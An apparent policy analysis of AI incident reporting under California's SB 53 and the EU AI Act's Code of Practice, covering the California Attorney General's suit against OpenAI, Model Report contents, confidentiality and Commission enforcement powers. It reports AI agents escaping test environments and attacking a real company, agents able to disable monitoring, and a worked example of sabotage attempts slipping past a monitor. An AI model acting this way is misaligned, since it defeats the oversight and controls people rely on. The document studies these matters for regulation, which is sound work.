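The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those incidents may also have appeared in summaries to OES, so Bonta's office could have been fighting for information that another state agency already had.

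Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, and Smalley identify two legal grounds. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Neither they nor Boone list SB 53 among the grounds or mention confidential filings with OES.

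SB 53 could still matter in the case, because California courts allow a breach of another statute to serve as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition claim. But the two grounds do not depend on SB 53. The law provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so an event below its reporting threshold can still break an older law.

The older laws also suit Bonta's aims better. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but to use that rule he would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to a danger large enough to count as catastrophic. SB 53's only remedy for a developer's violation of its reporting and safety rules is a civil penalty, but in the November suit Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and give up profits from the conduct.

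He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements or affected users separately, but the court order probably matters more than the money for a company of OpenAI's size.

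The state argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI was deceptive. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its public models' protections when it experiments with and trains new ones.

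Developers often test models this way to measure their full abilities, so the harder question for OpenAI is whether its test environment was secure enough. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point, but they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, which a court has yet to decide.

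### Proposals to change SB 53

On August 21, before Bonta sued, OpenAI published a request that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin describes OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, as the first major laboratory to call for changes to it. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

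SB 53's incident rules already apply to frontier models that a company has not released, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model partway through training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model still below that total does not yet count.

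The July intrusion fell outside the rules because it did too little harm, so extending the rules to earlier stages of development would not alone have covered it. The more important part of OpenAI's proposal is its description of a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That description does not require injury, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts.

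The proposal is also narrower because it concerns harm to third parties. It would not cover the agents that could disable OpenAI's own monitoring unless they also threatened another organisation. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models bypassing a company's internal controls. Monitoring for incidents is also a different duty from reporting them, so an amendment would have to specify whether developers must tell OES about each incident and whether the public would learn of it.

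State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing SB 53, the narrower law, was a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The intrusion might well have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, as developers can under SB 53's deception category.

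Governor Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge. He does not appear to have publicly endorsed either OpenAI's amendment or a return to the broader bill. OpenAI made its request ten days before the Legislature's two-year session ended on August 31, so quick action was unlikely. There appears to be no amending bill so far, and the next session opens on December 7.

### A complaint based on public documents

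In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53, claimed that the company had broken the law at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group based its claim on public documents, comparing the safety framework that OpenAI published in May with the system cards for the models the company released afterwards.

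In the framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not include these tiers.

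OpenAI had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, however, the framework does not assess loss of control, the category most relevant to the July intrusion.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, as it had told Fortune in February. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. This answer may work for the categories that both documents cover, but it is weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI assigned a tier and left it out of the system card, it may have broken the duty to publish summaries of its assessments and their results. If it assigned no tier, it may have broken its own framework, which SB 53 also prohibits. OpenAI would need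 to show that other work satisfied the commitment, or that the Midas Project misread the framework.

Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Anyone with the framework and the system cards can check for the tiers, but outsiders couldn't tell if OpenAI left loss of control out of a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

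## European Union: what a Model Report contains and when it is due

The EU's Code of Practice sets out the contents of a Model Report in detail, down to the minimum number of sample transcripts from each test, while California's SB 53 doesn't specify what its required summaries must contain. But signing the Code is voluntary, and the deadline for a report depends on when a company releases a model. California's summaries, by contrast, also cover models that companies never release.

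### From Article 55 to a document

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the companies that develop such models and offer them in the EU. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention a Model Report or set a date for sending one. Its duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models released before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

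The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, and one of them keeps an unofficial copy of the full text online (*Code of Practice*, Zacherl, 2025). Under Commitment 1, a company writes a framework that explains how it manages systemic risk across all its models. Under Commitment 7, it applies that framework to a particular model and sends the result, called the Model Report, to the AI Office.

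### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta had announced in advance that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

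Not every signatory has to submit Model Reports. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies without systemic-risk models may choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

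The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with Article 55. It doesn't have to submit a document called a Model Report or meet a fixed deadline for one, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges the alternatives that non-signatories offer. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

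### What an official would find in the report

A Model Report starts with a high-level description of the model, which under Measure 7.1 must cover its architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models on the market. The company must list the versions it sells or uses and explain how their safeguards differ. It must also provide the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and the topics on which the model should refuse to help, and describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

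Measure 7.2 covers the company's reasons for going ahead with a model. The Code requires the company to define measurable tiers for the same four risks as OpenAI's framework: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must then explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. For example, if the argument assumes that the model can't browse the internet, an official would know to ask again when the company adds a browser.

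Measure 7.3 covers the evidence for that argument. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance. It must compare the risk with and without its safeguards and describe the safeguards' limitations. It must also describe the staff, time and model access its evaluators had. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so an official could use the reported time to identify a rushed one.

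Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In the opening example, a company's monitoring software caught 37 of 40 sabotage attempts. Five random transcripts from those 40 would include at least one of the three missed attempts only about a third of the time, since 1 − (35 × 34 × 33)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.34. The Code also requires any transcript that materially helps to explain a risk, which should cover all three missed attempts, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

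Under the same measure, the company must name the kinds of attacker it aims to stop and explain how its security protections do so. For outside attackers that are not states, the Code describes a team roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The company must also provide what rivals would probably value most, an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how future versions may differ.

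Measure 7.4 covers outside evaluators, who must be financially independent of the company. The company must include the evaluators' available reports, subject to existing confidentiality agreements, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show either that the model is no riskier than one already assessed or that it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

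Under Measure 7.5, the company reports developments that could change systemic risk more broadly, such as a much more efficient training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Officials could use this to judge whether other companies' safeguards might soon fail too.

### Room for discretion

A Model Report must cover many items, but companies still choose most of the tests and define their own risk tiers. GovAI found that biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies. An official might therefore be unable to tell which of two models is more dangerous, even if both Model Reports fully follow the Code.

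*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. The criticism is too strong for signatories to the Code, which must justify their tiers, describe how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. But the Code doesn't expressly require a Model Report to explain why the company stopped testing when it did.

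A standard form would make Model Reports easier to compare, but the Commission does not appear to have published a template, detailed guidance or a commissioned study on Commitment 7. It has published a template for serious incident reports, described in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. In October 2026 it also released a study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk inside a company. A similar checklist for Model Reports would be useful.

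The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. Its July 2026 meeting covered safety and systemic risk management, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Two weeks later, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its work fits the Code.

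### Deadlines and permitted delays

The AI Office should learn of a model before it receives the report. The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the systemic-risk threshold or of learning that it will. Under the Code, the company must approve its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release.

A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the wider risk landscape. For about three weeks, officials may therefore have a company's argument that a model is safe, but not the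 test results behind it, while the public is already using the model.

The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and a better test that casts doubt on the old results. The company should finish the update within a reasonable time. If it is deliberately changing a model already on the market, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving the update internally.

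The company must also update the report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

The company can redact only what national security laws require it to, which might include the results of tests that used classified information. It can't redact trade secrets, but the AI Office has a duty to keep them confidential.

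### A release in June 2027

Larkfield, the invented developer from the California example, releases its model B on June 10, 2027. Suppose that Larkfield has signed the Code, releases B in the EU on the same day, and takes the full delay. B is its first model in the EU. In September, Larkfield gives B new tools.

| Date | What happens at Larkfield | What the AI Office must have |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | It learns that B will pass the EU's compute threshold | Nothing yet |
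| March 15 | Last possible day to notify the Commission, two weeks later | The notice that B meets the threshold |
| April 12 | Staff start using B; last possible day to approve the safety framework, four weeks after the notice | The framework, within five business days (by April 19) |
| June 10 (Thursday) | It releases B | The interim report |
| July 1 (Thursday) | The 15th business day after release | The full Model Report |
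| September 17 (Friday) | It finishes reassessing B with the new tools and approves the updated report | Nothing new yet |
| September 20 (Monday) | Users receive the new tools | Nothing new yet |
| September 24 (Friday) | The fifth business day after approval | The updated report |
| March 24, 2028 | Six months after the last update | Another update, unless an exception applies |

The count to July 1 starts on Friday, June 11, and excludes three weekends. No Belgian public holiday falls in the period. The Code's glossary doesn't define "business day", so an American company might also exclude June 18, when the United States will observe Juneteenth, and arrive at July 2.

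California's OES would receive a summary of Larkfield's April assessment on June 30, and the AI Office would receive the full Model Report, which would contain far more, the next day. Neither office would have received an assessment of B's risks before staff began using B. By then, the AI Office would have had the March notice, but that only has to show that B meets the threshold.

The permitted delay also applies to updates. If Larkfield used the delay in September and counted it from the normal deadline, the AI Office might not receive the full update until October 15, which is 25 days after users received the new tools. The office would have an interim report in the meantime.

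### The argument over six-month updates

The industry groups that called California's quarterly filings unnecessary could make the same objection to the Code's six-month updates. A fixed date can force a company to reassess a model it has learned nothing new about, using staff who could be testing its next model. On this view, events should trigger updates, as they already do elsewhere in the Code.

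The Code's exceptions address much of this objection. A company doesn't have to make a six-month update if its model hasn't changed or is about to be replaced, and it doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The six-month rule will seldom matter for a developer that releases a stronger model every two or three months, because its new models will require new reports before six months have passed.

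Updates should not depend on events alone, because the company decides whether an event has undermined its case for the model's safety and may have commercial reasons to decide that none has. A fixed interval also gives officials a date on which to ask why no update has arrived. However, the company makes the first judgement about whether the model has changed, so the interval works as a check only if the AI Office follows up.

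### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces the work for models that are unlikely to add risk. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The Code allows for negligible measurement error and for small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

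A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its report already submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, and the Code assumes it does if it developed the model. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify, because outsiders don't have its parameters.

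The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. A small, cheap version of a flagship model might qualify for all four of the Code's named risks, while a model with better hacking skills might qualify for all but the hacking risk. The company doesn't need outside evaluators for any risk for which the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to provide six-month updates.

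The company must still submit a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it was more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. Until then, the AI Office may have a report with little detail on a model whose main evidence of safety no longer holds.

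### The published summary

The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first.

| | Full Model Report | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| When the company owes it | For every systemic-risk model it places on the EU market | Only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk; never for a similarly safe or safer model |
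| Deadline | Market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None stated |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | High-level description |
| Safeguards | Full description, including limitations | High-level description |
| Plans for the next six months | Included | Not required |
| What the company may remove | Only what national security laws require | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

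In the sabotage example, the company would have to give the AI Office the results from before and after it adjusted the monitor, but could probably leave both counts out of the public summary. Companies that also fall under California's SB 53 must publish a report on each new model anyway, so the condition in Measure 10.2 matters most for European signatories that SB 53 doesn't cover.

### Models that stay inside the company

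The hardest legal question is whether the duties to assess and report risk cover a model that a company hasn't released. The argument that they don't rests on three passages in the AI Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act, says the duties apply "once" a model is on the market.

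cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a German think tank, applies this reading to the July 2026 intrusion. The model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, so the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting did not clearly apply. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to the same gap, noting that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released.

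The counter-argument is based on a model's lifecycle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission considers that duties apply from the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training, and continue through all later development. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that anything the original developer builds from the same pre-training run, before or after release, remains the same model. An unreleased upgrade to a model already on sale would therefore probably fall under Article 55.

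The Code uses similar language. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risk throughout the lifecycle, "including during development that occurs before and after" release, and to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This lifecycle language alone doesn't make the Model Report due earlier. Even if a company must assess a model from the first day of training, Commitment 7 still sets the report's deadline at market placement.

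*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act can apply to a model that a company uses internally. Staff usually connect a model to tools, code and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system, and the Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 states that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting only the work that comes before this point. If that is right, a signatory could owe a Model Report as soon as its European staff start using a new model.

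The same recital weakens this argument because it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that internal research qualifies. An official might answer that a model writing the code for the company's next product is essential to that product. Companies might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, though Pistillo thinks this exemption does not cover research aimed at products.

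Another obstacle to applying the Act is that a company could keep the model away from its European staff. Pistillo argues that the Act might still apply if those staff used the model's output, but he calls the whole matter an open question. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

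In the meantime, the AI Office may learn about the risks of internal models mainly from reports on released ones. Those reports must describe how the company has used the released model in its own work and plans to develop it further. They may arrive well after the company has started using its most capable model. Pistillo cites a May 2026 estimate by METR that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

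OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones. MLex (2026) reported that by September, lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether to update the Act to cover models still in testing. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks a real company.

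## European Union: who may read a Model Report and what the AI Office can do

A company can't black out trade secrets in its Model Report, so it has to trust the AI Office to keep them secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the officials who receive the report to keep it confidential, but leaves them several ways to share it. The Act also gives the Commission, which includes the AI Office, powers that California's OES lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand more information about a model, test it, require the company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company.

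### The confidentiality rule, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives all five paragraphs of the text. The first binds the Commission, the national authorities that police products on the market, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as a professor whom the AI Office asks for advice.

All of them must protect business secrets, including source code. They must also protect inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. A transcript showing how a model got past its monitor might have little commercial value, but officials could still withhold it on security grounds.

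The Act protects business secrets, with an exception taken from the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets. The exception covers freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An outside adviser who exposed a company for hiding a dangerous test result might rely on this exception, but it wouldn't override the duty to protect security.

Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must have adequate and effective cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it. The paragraph doesn't define "adequate", while the Code of Practice is more specific about the attackers that companies must guard against. Since a Model Report describes a company's defences, a thief might attack the AI Office first to learn them.

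The deletion rule is also open to interpretation. Officials may need an old report to judge whether a company's next model is more dangerous, and the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct in question. It could therefore justify keeping reports for years.

The third paragraph mostly concerns AI systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, and will seldom affect a Model Report. The fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could cite this paragraph when warning national cybersecurity agencies about a danger described in a Model Report. California's OES has no similar clause to cite for internal-use summaries.

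The fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states share confidential information when necessary with regulators outside the EU, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The wording may exclude a government research body with no regulatory powers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

### National authorities, the scientific panel and outside experts

The Code directs companies to give Model Reports to the AI Office, so a national authority needs a reason to ask for one. Under Article 75 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, an authority can request information from the AI Office if it is investigating a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and can't get what it needs about the underlying model. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. That might include the model's test results, but probably not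 the company's plans for the next six months.

National authorities probably won't use this route much for now. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2, 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

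Member states also have representatives on the AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before it evaluates a model. Board members would presumably learn why the office wanted the evaluation, but the consultation requirement doesn't entitle them to read the Model Report.

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to a systemic risk. If the panel needs a company's documents for its work, it can ask the Commission to request them. Under the panel's rules (Springlex, *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*), the AI Office assesses whether to make the request. The panel may therefore depend on the AI Office for the evidence it needs to point out a risk that the office has missed.

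Outside experts can see confidential material if the European Commission appoints them to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms for appointing them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security arrangements. Experts must declare their interests and promise to follow Article 78, and the Commission can dismiss them if they fail to protect secrets. The company may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

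A recent contract with an AI company doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A ban could have left the Commission with few candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

### Access for a company under investigation

A company accused of breaking the Act can ask to see the evidence once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for internal and confidential official papers. They can't share the contents with their client or anyone else who hasn't accepted the same terms.

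This could give one developer's advisers access to another developer's Model Report. If the Commission argued that a company's monitoring was poor by comparing it with a rival's report, that report would be in the file, and the accused company's outside experts could read it. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh its importance to the defence.

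Advisers who join the accused company or one of its competitors during the investigation, or within three years after it, must disclose the move and confirm that they no longer have access to the file. This rule prevents them from taking documents with them, but they would still remember how the rival's monitor worked.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, the right to request any document that the Commission holds, including one it received from a company. A journalist could therefore ask for a Model Report. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this once by another 15. If it refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

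The Commission would normally consult the company before deciding whether to disclose a document. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

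The main legal question is whether the Commission would have to examine the report passage by passage before refusing to release it. In cartel, merger and state aid cases, the EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing documents from the file would cause harm, so it can refuse without examining each one. The Commission could cite Article 78 to argue for a similar presumption here. Its argument would be strongest if it had opened formal proceedings against the company.

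The applicant could compare a Model Report to a clinical study report, which a drug company sends to the European Medicines Agency as evidence that its product is safe and effective. In January 2020, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision to release such a report, with limited redactions, on a drug made by PTC Therapeutics. The court held that an institution may rely on a presumption of confidentiality but doesn't have to. The ruling would therefore be more useful to an AI Office that wanted to disclose a Model Report than to a journalist challenging a refusal.

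If officials did go through the report, they would probably withhold the security measures and the plans for future models. They would find it harder to justify withholding a bare test result, such as the 37 catches out of 40 in the sabotage example. The company might still object that releasing the number would hurt sales.

### From a finding to a fine

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, includes a result from the earlier sabotage example in its Model Report on model B. After engineers improved the monitor, one attempt in 40 still got past it, and management accepted the risk. This finding could lead the Commission to use each of its powers in turn.

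| Power | What could lead to it | What Larkfield might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The report doesn't adequately explain why one miss in 40 is acceptable | Send further test records and the reasons for management's decision |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answer leaves officials unsure how often the monitor fails | Give officials or outside experts access to B |
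| Measures (Article 93) | In the Commission's own tests, the monitor misses one attempt in five | Strengthen its safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall B |
| Fine (Article 101) | Larkfield refuses, or carelessly misreported its results | Pay up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An information request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request can cover any documents a company draws up under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. The Commission could therefore ask Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, for whatever it uses in place of a Model Report.

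The Commission might have reason to formally request a report it already holds. It can fine a company for supplying misleading information, but the company could argue that this power covers only answers to formal requests. If the Commission formally requested the same report, the company could no longer make that argument.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when information from earlier requests isn't enough to judge whether the company complies. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk in the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A systemic risk investigation doesn't require a prior information request, so the office could start testing soon after reading a worrying Model Report.

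Larkfield's result of one miss in 40 trials would give officials good reason to test the monitor. A monitor that misses 11% of attempts would miss at most one of 40 about 5% of the time. If officials ran 400 trials and saw ten misses, the observed rate would be the same, but they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than about 4%.

The Commission can ask for any access that suits the purpose of an evaluation, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. It can request as much access as the company's own employees have, and require the company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Without those logs, Larkfield would find it harder to learn which tests they ran and train B to pass them.

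The European Commission's *Article 93* says the Commission can "request" measures from a company, but a company that doesn't comply can be fined. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. It can request risk mitigation only after it has carried out an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern. Even if Larkfield admitted in its own report that B was dangerous, officials would still have to evaluate B before they could request better safeguards under this provision.

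The same provision lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", without explicitly requiring an evaluation first. Read literally, the provision makes it easier to remove a model from the market than to require the company to make it safer. A court would probably expect the Commission to try a milder measure first. The company may offer to adopt its own safeguards in talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

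A recall is practical for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can block European customers. It is much less practical once people have downloaded the model's weights. If a model is used only inside the company, there is nothing on the market to recall.

In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This is probably the only power quick enough to affect a release, because the full Model Report may not arrive until after people have started using the model.

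Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, mishandles an information request, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Larkfield, with $700 million in revenue in 2026, the maximum would be $21 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

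The Commission must take into account any commitments the company has made under the Code. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond in writing to its preliminary findings. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The five-year limit for imposing a fine starts again whenever the Commission takes certain steps, such as sending an information request. It can't normally run for more than ten years in total, although time spent in court doesn't count.

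### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed them to Euractiv two days later. The same day, a spokesman said there were more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

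Most of the recipients seem to have been asked about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies and separate security questions to some developers of the most advanced models.

Virkkunen didn't name the developers. The Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. A Model Report should already cover much of this. The Commission may have asked because the reports left officials with questions, or because some of the recipients hadn't submitted one.

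OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been in the first round of requests. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. The article also notes that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

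Officials quoted in a news report carried by Euronext said both companies had privately told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the AI Office had received a confidential notice that Benifei didn't know about.

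By October, the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On October 9, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the questions to advanced developers included whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

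In November, the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were new questions or a fuller account of October's.

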